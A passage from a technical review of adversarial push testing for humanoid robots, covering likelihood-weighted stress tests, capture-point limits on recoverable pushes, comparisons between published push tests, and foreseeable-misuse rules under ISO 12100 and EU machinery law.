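Here $\mu$ is the average disturbance, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each part of the disturbance varies and how the parts vary together. For a single quantity, $M$ is the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation. A push of 25 N·s has $M = 1.25$, and a push of 40 N·s has $M = 3.125$.

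For a bell curve, the logarithm of the likelihood equals a constant minus $M^2/2$. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, use $M$ itself as the penalty. An earlier version, by Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, uses $\log(1+M)$. The choice can change the answer, as the total penalties for two contacts show. (A push of exactly 15 N·s costs nothing.)

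| Two contacts | $M^2/2$ | $M$ | $\log(1+M)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 N·s and 25 N·s | 1.56 | 2.50 | 1.62 |
| 40 N·s and 15 N·s | 4.88 | 3.13 | 1.42 |

The first two penalties favour the pair of moderate pushes, as the true likelihood does, but the third favours the hard push because $\log(1+M)$ barely rises for extreme values. When three pushes of 25 N·s are compared with one of 40, even the plain distance gives the hard push a lower penalty (3.13, against 3.75 for the three moderate pushes), although the three moderate pushes are still more likely. A tester who wants the most likely fall should therefore use the logarithm of the likelihood, or $M^2/2$ where the bell curve applies.

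### The likeliest fall is not the fall rate

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer argue that the most likely failure is useful partly because its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. The total probability of failure can still be much higher. If the most likely fall has a one-in-a-million chance per contact and there are 1,000 other ways to fall, each half as likely, the robot falls about once in 2,000 contacts.

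The bound also assumes that the search found the most likely failure of all. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer warn that a search can settle on a failure that is only the most likely of its kind. When Koren, Alsaif and colleagues ran two search methods on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, one found likelier collisions than the other, so the weaker method had missed the most likely failure.

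Corso, Kochenderfer and Lee (2020) add that the method may not explore the range of possible failures. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) similarly criticizes searches that converge on one extreme or likely failure. An engineer who fixes the cause of that failure may leave an unrelated weakness in place.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat estimating a failure rate, such as a robot's fall rate, as a separate task from finding any failure or the most likely one. They recommend importance sampling when failures are rare. The tester draws hard pushes more often than they would really occur, then gives each resulting fall less weight to compensate.

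Suppose the robot in the example falls whenever a push reaches 40 N·s. Random bumps would cause about one fall in 1,125 bumps. If the tester instead draws pushes from a bell curve centred on 40 N·s, half of them cause a fall. Each fall is then weighted by the ratio of the push's real likelihood to its artificial one, which is 0.0076 at 40 N·s and 0.0011 at 45 N·s. After 1,000 pushes, the weights of the roughly 500 falls add up to about 0.9, which gives a fall rate of 0.089%, the same as under random bumps.

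### From a chance per contact to an interval

Few people can judge whether 0.089% per contact is a lot. If a robot has $n$ contacts a day and each has a probability $p$ of being at least as hard as some limit, the expected interval between such contacts is

$$T = \frac{1}{np}.$$

A robot with 20 contacts a day receives a push of 40 N·s or more every 56 days on average. If the contacts are independent, it still has a 37% chance of going 56 days without one. Among 1,000 such robots, a push this hard would happen about 18 times a day, so anyone setting a limit such as "once in ten years" has to specify whether it applies to one robot or to the whole fleet.

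The interval for two pushes also depends on their timing. Suppose they threaten the robot only if they come within two seconds of each other. If the 20 contacts fall at random over a ten-hour day, the chance that another contact follows a given one within two seconds is 0.11%. Two pushes of 25 N·s or more would then come that close together once in 11 years, so the pair is far rarer than the single hard push.

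People don't bump into robots at random moments, though, and somebody who shoves a robot may well shove it again. If one contact in ten leads to another within two seconds, the pair occurs every 45 days and is again more likely than the single push. The two are equally likely when about 8% of contacts have such a follow-up. The earlier comparison therefore holds only if a second contact is certain. A simulator needs to include the option of no contact at each step, with its own probability, or the adversary will be penalized too little for extra pushes.

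A tester can use the same conversion to interpret a clean test record. The 200 clean runs in *SafeMind*, for example, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.5% per push. If all 20 daily contacts resembled the test push, the robot could still fail every three or four days. To support a claim of no more than one fall in ten years at 20 contacts a day, a tester would need about 219,000 random contacts without a fall.

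### Disturbances that coincide

The ETH attacks showed that two small disturbances together can topple a robot that withstands either one alone. A likelihood limit also takes into account how often the two would coincide.

Suppose one contact in 1,125 reaches 40 N·s, a knee is too hot for full torque 1% of the time, and the robot spends 2% of its time on the steepest ramp. If the three are independent, they coincide in one contact in 5.6 million, or once in 770 years at 20 contacts a day. If the adversary's budget allows the worst push, fault and slope together, the test would then cover a combination far rarer than any one of them.

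But climbing a ramp heats the knees. If the knee is too hot for 30% of the robot's time on the ramp, the interval drops to 26 years, even though each disturbance is as common as before.

The difference is larger when one event causes the next. Imagine a robot that slips on a wet floor and stumbles into a person. In any given minute of its ten-hour day, there is a 2% chance that the floor is wet. The robot has a 10% chance of slipping during a wet minute but only 0.01% during a dry one, and a slip has a 30% chance of ending in contact with a person. The chance of the whole chain is

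$$0.02 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.0006$$

per minute, or about once every three days. If the tester knew only the overall rates of wet floors, slips and contacts and multiplied them together, the answer would be once in more than three years.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, but they let the distribution depend on the state of the simulation. That state can include a cause of disturbances, such as a wet floor or a hostile person nearby, that makes slips or further shoves more likely while it lasts. The covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance can also represent some of these links as correlations between disturbances. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues use a matrix without correlations, so unusual pedestrian movement and unusual sensor error are independent in their model.

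In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified six causes of humanoid falls in hardware experiments: sensor noise, outside forces, slips, trips, delays and a mismatch between the robot and the model used to train it. They found that these causes rarely act alone. To train a controller that helps the G1 fall more safely, they simulated 81,920 runs that each included one to three causes, chosen according to how often they had observed those causes together.

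Combining disturbances according to how often they coincide is better than combining them arbitrarily, but these frequencies can mislead if they come only from records of falls. Suppose 1% of minutes include a shove and 1% include a slip, independently, and the robot falls only when both happen. Every fall would then involve both, although they coincide in only one minute in 10,000. To estimate how often disturbances coincide, an operator also has to record the times when the robot stayed up.

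### Nobody has measured the distribution

The main objection to likelihood limits is that nobody appears to have published a distribution of the pushes that legged robots receive in use. The measurements of bumps, shoves and kicks described earlier show how strong these can be, but not how often robots receive them. For ACAS X, radar records of real flights were available. In the pedestrian tests, by contrast, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues chose the spread of the pedestrian's movements so that the simulated person would cross the road with little sideways motion, and left a more realistic model to later work.

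The gap matters most for rare, hard pushes, because those decide whether the robot falls. The bell curve in the example is already suspect, as it makes 3% of bumps smaller than zero. A log-normal curve avoids this. It has no negative values and a longer tail of large ones, and it can have the same average and standard deviation. These are the expected intervals for a robot with 20 contacts a day:

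| Push of at least | Bell curve | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 N·s | half a day | half a day |
| 40 N·s | 56 days | 4 days |
| 60 N·s | 15,000 years | 40 days |
| 80 N·s | 600 billion years | 10 months |

The curves give similar probabilities for ordinary bumps but vastly different ones for a push of 80 N·s, roughly the estimate for a trained front kick or an average man's long shove. A short study might not show which curve is correct. In 100 contacts, the expected number of pushes above 40 N·s is 0.1 under the bell curve and 1.4 under the log-normal. Even if the log-normal were correct, about a quarter of studies that size would record no push above 40 N·s. Using the log-normal also reverses the earlier result, making one push of 40 N·s more likely than two consecutive pushes of 25 N·s.

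One response is to choose a wide distribution on purpose, so that errors make the test too hard instead of too easy. But a wider distribution also allows larger pushes. A limit of once in ten years allows up to 49 N·s under the bell curve and 108 N·s under the log-normal. A still wider curve would allow pushes that no person can deliver and leave the adversary almost unlimited. It therefore makes sense to keep a cap on size as well, based on what people and machines can physically do.

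Running the search under several competing distributions is more informative than using only one. A fall that is fairly likely under all of them deserves attention first. If a fall is likely only under the log-normal curve, the operator can settle whether that curve is right by counting pushes above 40 N·s. If the bell curve were right, one robot would need about 560 days to record ten such pushes, but a fleet of 100 would need less than a week.

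Without field data, the most useful response is to report results in a form that works for any assumed rate. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) partly does this. It draws the duration of each push evenly between zero and a maximum, raises that maximum in stages to 0.3 s, and reports failures for each band. Since every band starts at zero, the severe ones also contain mild pushes, which lower the failure rate. Separate bands would show the rate for longer pushes directly. For example, if 6% of pushes up to 0.2 s caused a fall and 10% of pushes up to 0.3 s did, the rate for pushes between 0.2 and 0.3 s would be 18%.

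If a test reports the fall rate for each size of push, anyone can estimate how often the robot would fall under their own distribution of pushes. In Liu's simulations, the G1 fell in none of the pushes at 10 N·s, 21% at 20 N·s and 32% at 30 N·s. Suppose that in a quiet shop 90% of bumps are around 10 N·s, 9% around 20 and 1% around 30. The robot would fall at 2.2% of contacts, which is once every two or three days with 20 contacts a day, or once every 23 days with two. In a busy shop with shares of 50%, 35% and 15%, it would fall at 12% of contacts, or more than twice a day with 20 contacts. An operator who later measures the real shares can redo the calculation without simulating more pushes.

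### Does it matter where the search begins?

The adversary can also use a likelihood model to choose which disturbances to try first. By the theorem of Weng and colleagues mentioned earlier, every way of ordering or sampling the same set of disturbances finds falls equally fast when averaged over all conceivable robots, so by that measure the choice can't help.

Suppose, for example, that a tester can push a robot from the left, from the right or from behind, and that the robot either survives or falls each time. There are eight possible robots, one for each combination of results. Whatever order the tester chooses, the first push topples four of them, the second topples two more and the third one more, leaving one that survives all three. Learning from earlier results doesn't help either. Of the four robots that survive a push from the left, a push from the right would topple two, and so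 would a push from behind, so the tester has no reason to prefer one to the other.

The theorem depends on treating all eight robots as equally likely. In the full version, a robot in any state may respond to any push by jumping to any other state, but real robots obey mechanics. Suppose the three pushes are 10, 20 and 30 N·s from the same side, and a robot that falls under one also falls under anything harder. Only four of the eight robots are then possible, and the order of the pushes matters a great deal. Starting with 30 N·s makes three of the four fall on the first push and shows that the other withstands all three pushes, while starting with 10 N·s makes only one fall.

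Weng and colleagues accept this, noting that adaptive searches succeed in practice because real systems are never complete black boxes, and that their own Cassie tests do not meet the theorem's conditions. Other tests of legged robots also suggest that adaptive searches work in practice. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) compared a guided search with random sampling on a simulated four-legged robot, with 30 tests for each method. The guided search found a more varied set of failures, though the comparison was repeated only twice. The ETH adversary provides stronger evidence, because it toppled a robot after 1,000 random trials had failed to do so.

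The theorem is still a useful warning about relying on incorrect knowledge. In the Cassie tests, a harder push was not always worse, and the two controllers were weak in different directions, so it makes sense to use some tests on pushes that the model rates as unpromising.

### Ranking budgets by what stays safe

The theorem doesn't cover methods that use different sets of disturbances, so Weng and colleagues propose a way to rank such methods by how aggressive their tests are. A robot that passes the more aggressive of two tests should also pass the milder one. Neither the size of the pushes nor the share of runs that end in a fall guarantees this, so they reject both as measures of aggressiveness.

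Their alternative starts from an almost-safe set. This is a set of states, none of them a fall, that the robot rarely leaves: if it starts at a random point in the set, the chance that the test drives it out is at most some small $\varepsilon$. Test 1 is more aggressive than test 2 if its almost-safe set lies entirely inside the other,

$$\Phi_1 \subset \Phi_2.$$

Here is an invented case with four walking speeds, where each entry shows whether the robot stays up in practically every run:

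| Walking speed | Pushes from the side | Pushes from the front | Pushes from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | falls | falls | falls |
| 0.2 m/s | safe | safe | falls |
| 0.4 m/s | safe | safe | falls |
| 0.6 m/s | falls | safe | safe |

The side test is more aggressive than the front test because it makes the robot fall at every speed where the front test does. The test from behind causes falls at more speeds than the side test, but not at 0.6 m/s, where the side test does. It therefore isn't more aggressive than the side test, and neither of the two can replace the other.

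The Cassie experiments applied this to real controllers in simulation. The robot began each ten-second run at a speed between −0.2 and 0.8 m/s, while speeding up, slowing down or walking steadily, and had to settle at 0.4 m/s. The tester alternated one-second pushes with one-second pauses. To compare two sets of forces, which caused falls in 17% and 10% of runs, the team mapped the almost-safe set under one of them, then started new runs inside it and applied the other forces. The robot passed, so the forces used for the mapping were at least as aggressive as the others, with 99.99% confidence. The comparison took 9,206 runs, about half the 18,482 needed to map the second almost-safe set from scratch.

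In that experiment, the ranking agreed with the fall rates. The clearest disagreement came from the team's tests of driving software. A learned adversary caused crashes in 41% of runs against one driving program, compared with 16% for a simpler strategy based on official test procedures. Yet about 7% of starting conditions were unsafe only against the simpler strategy. In one of them, the learned adversary cut in and braked too early, which gave the other car time to stop, while the simpler strategy waited and caused a collision.

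Budgets built from a single likelihood model are easy to rank. A once-in-ten-years budget includes every disturbance in a once-a-year budget, so it is at least as aggressive for an adversary that tries everything. Budgets from two sites may each include disturbances that the other excludes, for instance if one site has harder shoves and the other has wetter floors. A robot that passes the test for the first site may then fail the test for the second, regardless of which test produced more falls.

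Mapping an almost-safe set requires many more tests as the number of relevant conditions grows. The Cassie map covered only speed and whether the robot was speeding up or slowing down. If a tester divides each condition into ten levels, two conditions give 100 combinations and six give a million, without including any of the G1's 29 joint angles. Weng and colleagues suggest using coarser maps and starting from a region that engineers already expect to be safe, which again requires some knowledge of the robot.

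## Disturbances that no controller could survive

A likelihood limit removes disturbances that are too rare to matter, but some common ones may be impossible to survive. A disturbance is recoverable if some controller on the same robot body, in the same surroundings, could have avoided the fall. Only falls from recoverable disturbances count against a controller, because no controller could have prevented the others.

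Counting falls that no controller could have avoided distorts comparisons. Suppose 40 of the 100 pushes in a test are unrecoverable, and one controller falls 50 times and another 45 times. On the 60 recoverable pushes, the first falls 10 times and the second 5 times. The first is therefore twice as likely to fall on a recoverable push, but the totals make the two controllers look similar.

When a test uses several pushes, the tester has to judge the whole sequence. A controller may respond so badly to the first push that the robot is leaning outwards on one foot when the second arrives, and no controller could then prevent a fall. If another controller would have left the robot in a posture from which it could survive the second push, the sequence was recoverable and the fall counts as a failure of the tested controller.

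### Where the foot has to land

The usual starting point is the linear inverted pendulum, a model that treats the robot as a single mass on a weightless leg and keeps the mass at a constant height $z$. Let $x$ be the horizontal position of the mass, $v$ its speed, and $p$ the point on the ground where the foot pushes. Gravity accelerates the mass away from $p$:

$$\ddot{x} = \omega^2 (x - p), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/z}.$$

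In 2006, Jerry Pratt and colleagues used this model to define the capture point,

$$\xi = x + \frac{v}{\omega}.$$

Its rate of change is $\dot{\xi} = v + \ddot{x}/\omega$, and substituting the first equation gives

$$\dot{\xi} = \omega(\xi - p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \xi(t) - p = \big(\xi(0) - p\big)\,e^{\omega t}.$$

If the foot is exactly at the capture point, the point stays still and the mass comes to rest above it. Otherwise, the distance between the foot and the capture point grows exponentially until the robot puts a foot somewhere else. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* explains that, in this model, a robot can't keep its balance without a new contact once its capture point has left the area under its feet.

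A short push immediately moves the capture point by $\Delta v/\omega$, or $J/(m\omega)$ for an impulse $J$. For a robot standing still with its centre of mass at 0.7 m, $\omega$ is 3.74 per second, so a velocity change of 1 m/s moves the capture point 0.27 m away from the foot. If the robot needs 0.3 s to take a step, this distance grows by a factor of $e^{1.12} = 3.07$, and the foot has to land 0.82 m away.

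If the robot's legs are 0.65 m long, that step is longer than the leg. By the time the foot lands, the body has moved 0.37 m, so the foot has to be 0.45 m ahead of it. A straight leg reaches that far only if the hip drops to about 0.47 m above the floor. The foot also has to travel at an average of 2.7 m/s, and it needs a friction coefficient of about $0.45/0.7 = 0.65$ to avoid slipping when it lands, which is more than any of the wet tiles described earlier provided.

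A velocity change of 1 m/s is only slightly more than the 0.95 m/s change caused when an inattentive adult walks into a 35 kg robot. An ordinary bump may therefore be close to the most such a robot can absorb in a single step.

The distance a step has to cover grows exponentially with the time the step takes, from 0.56 m at 0.2 s to 1.19 m at 0.4 s.

### Recovery in several steps

A robot that can't reach the capture point with one step may still reduce the gap and take another. Twan Koolen, Pratt and others extended the analysis to any number of steps. Let $L$ be the longest step and $T$ the shortest time in which the robot can take it. If $d_N$ is the largest gap from which $N$ steps are enough, then

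$$d_N = (d_{N-1} + L)\,e^{-\omega T}, \qquad d_0 = 0.$$

The formula works backwards from the end. During the first step, the gap grows by a factor of $e^{\omega T}$. The step then shortens it by $L$, and the remaining gap must be small enough for the other $N-1$ steps to handle.

So far the foot has been a single point. A real foot has length, and torque at the ankle can shift the pressure towards its edge. If the edge is a distance $r$ beyond the ankle, the robot can survive a gap of $r$ without stepping, and every other limit also rises by $r$. Multiplying the gaps by $\omega$ turns them into velocity changes. These are the limits for the robot with its centre of mass at 0.7 m, if it can take steps of up to 0.6 m:

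| | No step | One step | Two steps | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point foot, 0.3 s per step | 0 m/s | 0.73 m/s | 0.97 m/s | 1.08 m/s |
| Foot edge at 0.1 m, 0.3 s per step | 0.37 m/s | 1.11 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 1.46 m/s |
| Foot edge at 0.1 m, 0.2 s per step | 0.37 m/s | 1.44 m/s | 1.94 m/s | 2.39 m/s |

A robot can't recover from every push, even with an unlimited number of steps. If the gap grows by more than the length of a full step while the foot is in the air, the robot falls further behind with each step. With steps of 0.3 s, most of the benefit comes from the first two.

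The bottom row is optimistic because, after the first step, the trailing foot has to pass the other one and can travel up to 1.2 m. At a step time of 0.2 s, that requires an average foot speed of 6 m/s. However, a robot that can run spends part of each stride in the air, which the model doesn't cover.

### What the model leaves out

The model also has no arms, trunk or surroundings. A person about to tip forwards bends at the hip and swings their arms, which briefly makes the ground push back harder. A humanoid can do the same, but the benefit ends when its joints reach the end of their range.

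A handhold can help much more. *Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* tested this in simulation with Alex, a humanoid that can brace its hands against nearby surfaces. Without using its hands, Alex survived pushes to the pelvis of up to 15.6 to 23.0 N·s, depending on whether it was standing, walking sideways or walking backwards. With planned hand contacts, this limit rose to between 29.4 and 42.3 N·s, an average gain of 89%. When the robot was walking sideways, moving the contact 15 cm from the nearest reachable point raised the limit by 16%.

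The gap grows exponentially while the robot reaches for a surface to brace against, just as it does during a step. The planner assumes that the hand accelerates at up to 9 m/s² and takes $\sqrt{s/9}$ seconds to cover $s$ metres, which is 0.21 s for 0.4 m. By then, the gap has roughly doubled. This may partly explain why much of the benefit came from the hand's impact with the surface, which surprised the researchers. In the walking tests on the real robot, the hand touched the wall for only about 55 milliseconds.

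The Alex figures also show how far a controller's limit can lie below the limit of the body. The researchers state that an impulse of 4 N·s moves the capture point by 1.6 cm, which implies a mass of about 75 kg if the centre of mass is 0.9 m high. At that mass, the standing robot's limit of 15.6 N·s without hands changes its velocity by only 0.2 m/s and moves the capture point by 6 cm. A robot can absorb about that much with its feet in place, so a better stepping controller could probably withstand much larger impulses on the same body.

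These limits come from a binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval between a push the robot survives and one it doesn't. That method relies on a sharp limit, and the Digit tests cast doubt on limits of that kind. Each push also arrived at a fixed moment in the simulation.

Other omissions make the simple model overestimate the disturbances a robot can survive. It assumes that the foot never slips, that the motors are strong enough, and that the floor is clear wherever the foot needs to land. It also ignores that the legs may block each other when a push comes from the side. The model can therefore be wrong in either direction, so its limits need to be checked against tests.

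### Six push tests on one scale

Several papers from 2026 contain such tests. *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller that uses a depth camera to adapt its movements to the terrain. *HIPC* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined a motion planner with a separate controller and knocked the robot over to see whether it would get up. *iGPC* (Muraleedharan, Butt and colleagues, 2026) pushed a robot that could grab a handrail.

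The table compares their pushes with the earlier ones. All the robots are simulated G1s except the real Booster T1 that Chen and colleagues tested.

The 35 kg mass in three rows is an assumption taken from Liu, and the velocity change for the T1 is based on an assumed mass of 30 kg.

| Test and mass | Push | Impulse | Velocity change | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, 35 kg | 50–300 N for 0.1 s, torso | 5–30 N·s | 0.14–0.86 m/s | Tilt over 45°, or no steady stance within 10 s | 0% to 32% fail as force rises |
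| Wang and colleagues, 35 kg assumed | 50–200 N for 0.2 s, pelvis | 10–40 N·s | 0.29–1.1 m/s | Not back on heading and speed within 5 s | 39% fail on new motions, 59% on training motions |
| Han and colleagues, 35 kg assumed | 500 N for 0.1 s, torso | 50 N·s | 1.4 m/s | Pelvis below 0.45 m and tilt over 57° for 0.2 s | Push chosen to cause falls |
| Chen and colleagues, 30 kg assumed | 10 kg ball, point of contact unspecified | Up to about 50 N·s | Up to 1.7 m/s | A fall, not defined further | No falls in the trials shown |
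| Lee and colleagues, 33 kg | Velocity set directly on the robot's base | 50–149 N·s | 1.5–4.5 m/s | Torso contact, base below 0.30 m, or tilt over about 53° | Best controller fails in 9% at 3.0 m/s |
| Muraleedharan and colleagues, 35 kg assumed | Two pushes, point of contact unspecified | 88–105 N·s | 2.5–3.0 m/s | Knee, pelvis, torso or head on the ground | 40% fall with legs only, 17% with a rail |

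The table makes little sense as a ranking. Han and colleagues chose 50 N·s to make a G1 fall, but the weakest controller tested by Lee and colleagues survived nearly the same nominal impulse, 49.5 N·s, more than 80% of the time. Liu's controller failed in 32% of trials with a velocity change of 0.86 m/s, whereas the legs-only controller in the handrail test fell in 2.3% of trials at about twice that, 1.5 to 2.0 m/s. Better control may explain part of these differences, but the tests also differ in how the robot is pushed and what counts as a failure.

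### Force on the torso and velocity set in the simulator

A force on the torso moves the upper body first, while the feet stay on the ground. If a simulator instead sets the velocity of the robot's base and leaves the joint speeds unchanged, every part of the robot, including the feet, suddenly moves at the new speed. The floor then pushes back on any foot touching it, which may absorb part of the change before the controller responds.

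A rough calculation of how large this effect could be treats the robot as a stiff, uniform rod whose centre of mass is 0.7 m high. If the whole rod is moving at 3.0 m/s when its lower end catches on the floor, it starts to pivot, and its centre of mass keeps only three quarters of its speed, or 2.25 m/s. A short push with the same impulse on the same rod at a height of 0.93 m, roughly where a small humanoid's upper torso is, would give the centre of mass the full 3.0 m/s. For the rod, a torso push is therefore a third more severe than a velocity change set in the simulator with the same nominal impulse.

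A real robot's bent knees and hips can give way and its feet may skid, so the floor could absorb quite a different share of the push. Lee and colleagues point out that the push acts directly on the robot's momentum and on the contact forces at its feet. A combined measure of these quantities reached six times its normal level within 20 milliseconds, while the joints took 160 milliseconds to show half of their response. But the measure includes the robot's speed, which the push changes by definition, so it doesn't show how much the feet absorbed.

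A tester could easily check this by applying 99 N·s to the same robot with the same controller, once as a velocity change and once as a 990 N force on the torso for 0.1 s. Comparing the speed of the centre of mass shortly after each push would show how much of the difference comes from how the push is applied. Without that comparison, the 3.5 m/s that the best controller survived is weak evidence that a G1 could survive a well-executed front kick, even though the estimate for such a kick is only 2.2 m/s.

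### Different definitions of failure

A robot might drop to its knees with its torso upright, then stand up again two seconds later. Muraleedharan and colleagues would count this as a fall if the knees pressed on the ground with more than 10 N for three control steps in a row. Liu would count it as a recovery, and so would Lee and colleagues if the robot's base stayed above 0.30 m.

Wang and colleagues instead measured whether a robot following recorded human movements returned to within set limits of the recording's heading and horizontal speed. The robot could pass without being upright, so they warn against reading the result as a rate of recovery from falls. They also pooled results across four forces and seven types of terrain, including stairs and boxes. In a separate set of recordings balanced across six kinds of movement, the robot was already outside the limits at some point in the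 second before the push in 20% of runs. Some of the failures in the table may therefore have had little to do with the push.

Comparisons within a single paper are much safer. Muraleedharan and colleagues gave each controller 512 matched trials at each push level. At 2.0 to 2.5 m/s, the legs-only controller fell in 18.4% of trials, and the controller that could grab the rail using its own sensors fell in 4.9%. The direction of the effect is clear, but the rail may not explain the entire gap, because the second controller also had extra training in using supports.

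Liu's evidence on walls is harder to interpret. The controller recovered from every push in rooms with walls, but from 68% of the strongest pushes on open floor. The pushes in walled rooms included 150 N pushes with the wall 1.4 m away and 150 N pushes directed away from the wall. A wall can't hold up a robot that doesn't touch it, so some other condition probably differed between the open-floor and walled tests.

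### Ways to set the ceiling

The ceiling is the disturbance strength above which a tester stops counting falls against the controller. It can't be a single number for a robot because it depends on the direction of the disturbance, friction and the space available for a step. Wang and colleagues show that details of the surroundings can matter too. When their real G1 was kicked near a block, it lifted its leg over the block to recover, and when it was pushed near stairs, it stepped up onto them. Both obstacles would have removed part of the free floor that the simple model needs.

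A physical model is the most transparent basis for a ceiling because it doesn't depend on any existing controller. The pendulum model takes minutes to apply, but it can label a recoverable push impossible because it ignores arms and handholds. A tester can get a better estimate by modeling the full robot, including friction and the torque limit of every joint, and having a computer search for a motion that avoids a fall. If the search finds one, the push is recoverable in that simulator, but a failed search doesn't prove the push impossible because it may have missed a motion that works. The search also must not use advance information about the push, because the simulated robot could then lean into the push before it arrives, which no controller could do.

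If the best known controller recovers from a push, that directly shows the robot's body can survive it, so a fall under another controller is a failure of that controller. But the best controller overall need not be the best for every push. In the hardest handrail test, the controller with perfect information about the scene fell in 22.7% of trials, while the one that relied on its sensors fell in 17.2%.

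One solution is to test several controllers on the same pushes and count a push as recoverable if any of them survives it. This is useful when their weaknesses lie in different directions, as with the two Cassie controllers. In the hardest set of 512 trials in the handrail test, the three controllers fell 88, 116 and 207 times. Between 0 and 88 pushes could have toppled all three, with about 8 expected if their falls were independent. At least 424 of the pushes were therefore recoverable, and perhaps nearly all of them, but the exact number can't be known without results for each push.

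One recovery near the limit can be luck, as the Digit tests showed, so a tester could replay each push 20 times with small variations and require one controller to survive at least half of those replays. All the controllers must run on the same body, with the same motors, feet and access to handholds.

A human of similar size is a more intuitive comparison, but people have quick reflexes and flexible bodies, while motors can be stronger or faster than muscles, so a person's limit is not the robot's limit. It is closer to what the public might expect of the robot. The G1 is 1.27 m tall, so its human counterpart is a child, and it would be unethical to push children until they fall, but results from adults can be scaled down. In the pendulum model, if step lengths are proportional to height and step times are adjusted to match, the recoverable velocity change grows with the square root of height.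 If an adult with a centre of mass at 1.0 m can recover from a velocity change of 1 m/s, the equivalent for a robot with a centre of mass at 0.7 m is 0.84 m/s.

The most defensible approach is probably to combine demonstrated recoveries with a model that deliberately overestimates what the robot can do. A fall counts against the controller if another controller has reliably survived the push, but not if survival is impossible even in the model. For the example robot, steps of 1 m every 0.15 s would raise the limit to 5.3 m/s, and the trailing foot would have to move at up to 13 m/s. The robot is very unlikely to recover from a push above that limit. If the velocity changes set by Lee and colleagues turn out to be comparable with real pushes, falls from pushes between 3.5 and 5.3 m/s remain undecided, and testers should report them separately.

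### Hazards that every present robot fails

The main objection to a ceiling based on present robots is that it can hide real hazards. Suppose a shop has an aisle so narrow that a robot has no room to step. If an average man gives the robot a short shove there, changing its velocity by about 1.35 m/s, the robot falls with every available controller. If the tester labels the shove unrecoverable and drops it, the report shows no failures, although such a shove will knock the robot over in that aisle.

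A ceiling can also make the test easier for a manufacturer that saves money on weak motors and short feet, because they make more pushes unrecoverable. The controller may perform as well as that body allows, but the customer's robot still falls more easily. A manufacturer could also lower the ceiling by comparing its controller only with poor ones.

Unrecoverable disturbances should not count towards the balance score but should stay in the test. They belong in a separate class, in which the tester expects a fall, assesses it in the same way as for the hardest shoves and kicks, and also records what the robot does on the floor. The results then still include, for example, an unrecoverable shove in a narrow aisle. Even if no new software would help, the operator can respond by widening the aisle, keeping the robot out of it or buying a robot with a different body.

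Han and colleagues provide a partial example of such a test. After the 500 N push, they counted a trial only if the robot had fallen, then told it to stand up in the same place. A recovery counted as a success if the robot stayed upright for one second and did not collapse again before the run ended. The robot succeeded in 53% of the falls, taking 7.2 s on average from the start of the push. The average covers only the successes, and they warn that a method that recovered only from the easiest falls would look fast.

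The test doesn't measure the danger to other people. People can trip over a robot that spends seven seconds getting up in a crowded shop, and its arms and legs are moving the whole time. For this class, a tester would need to add objects or dummies around the robot and record the force of each contact.

Tests should also score balance and recovery from a fall separately. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* trains a single controller to resist pushes, take steps, fall compliantly and stand up again. The controller's 93.4% recovery rate includes getting up from the floor. If a test combined the two abilities in one score, a robot that fell at every nudge but always got up would score as well as one that never fell.

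The boundary between survivable and unsurvivable disturbances will move as controllers improve. If testers record the size, direction, timing and location of every push, they can rescore old results when a new controller survives a push that used to topple every robot. A fall that was excusable when the robot went on sale may then show that its software needs an update.

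## From foreseeable misuse to a written budget

Even if a push is likely and survivable, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer had to plan for it. Safety law and standards address that question, mostly by setting out how the manufacturer should decide.

### Predictable behaviour and risk

Most machine designers start from ISO 12100, the general international standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery. The manufacturer first defines the intended use, including what the machine does, where, and who is nearby. It then identifies reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The standard's examples include carelessness, reflexes when something goes wrong, shortcuts, and the behaviour of children.

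The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, contains almost the same definition and applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the text as first published). Until then the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies, and its definition is the same in substance. A manufacturer that forbids pushing in the manual still has to consider pushes, because the definition covers behaviour that goes against the instructions.

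Neither ISO 12100 nor the Regulation gives a force or an impulse that a robot must withstand. The manufacturer has to estimate the risk, which combines how severe the harm could be with how probable it is. Under ISO 12100, the probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether people can avoid the harm. For a robot that may topple, a rough estimate of the number of people it hits in a year is

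$$H = n\,p_{\text{fall}}\,p_{\text{near}}\,p_{\text{hit}},$$

where $n$ is the number of hard shoves a year, $p_{\text{fall}}$ the chance that a shove topples the robot, $p_{\text{near}}$ the chance that somebody is within reach of the fall, and $p_{\text{hit}}$ the chance that this person fails to get clear.

Suppose a shop robot receives a hard shove once a month and falls half the time. If a child is within reach in 10% of those falls and fails to get clear in half of those cases, the robot hits a child about once every three years. A manufacturer with 100 such robots should expect about 30 of these collisions a year. The fall of a 35 kg robot releases about 206 J, as calculated earlier, so some of the children could be seriously injured.

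ISO 12100 also ranks the remedies, with design changes first, guards and other protective devices second, and warnings last. A "do not push" sign is therefore no substitute for a better controller, a lighter robot or a barrier that keeps children out of reach.

### A shove, a kick and a baseball bat

A customer's shove is easy to foresee. People nudge a robot to see what it does, or because it ignored an offered hand, as in the video from Saratov. Such a shove is foreseeable even if the shop staged that scene. A manufacturer whose advertising shows staff shoving the robot would find it especially hard to claim it had not foreseen customers doing the same.

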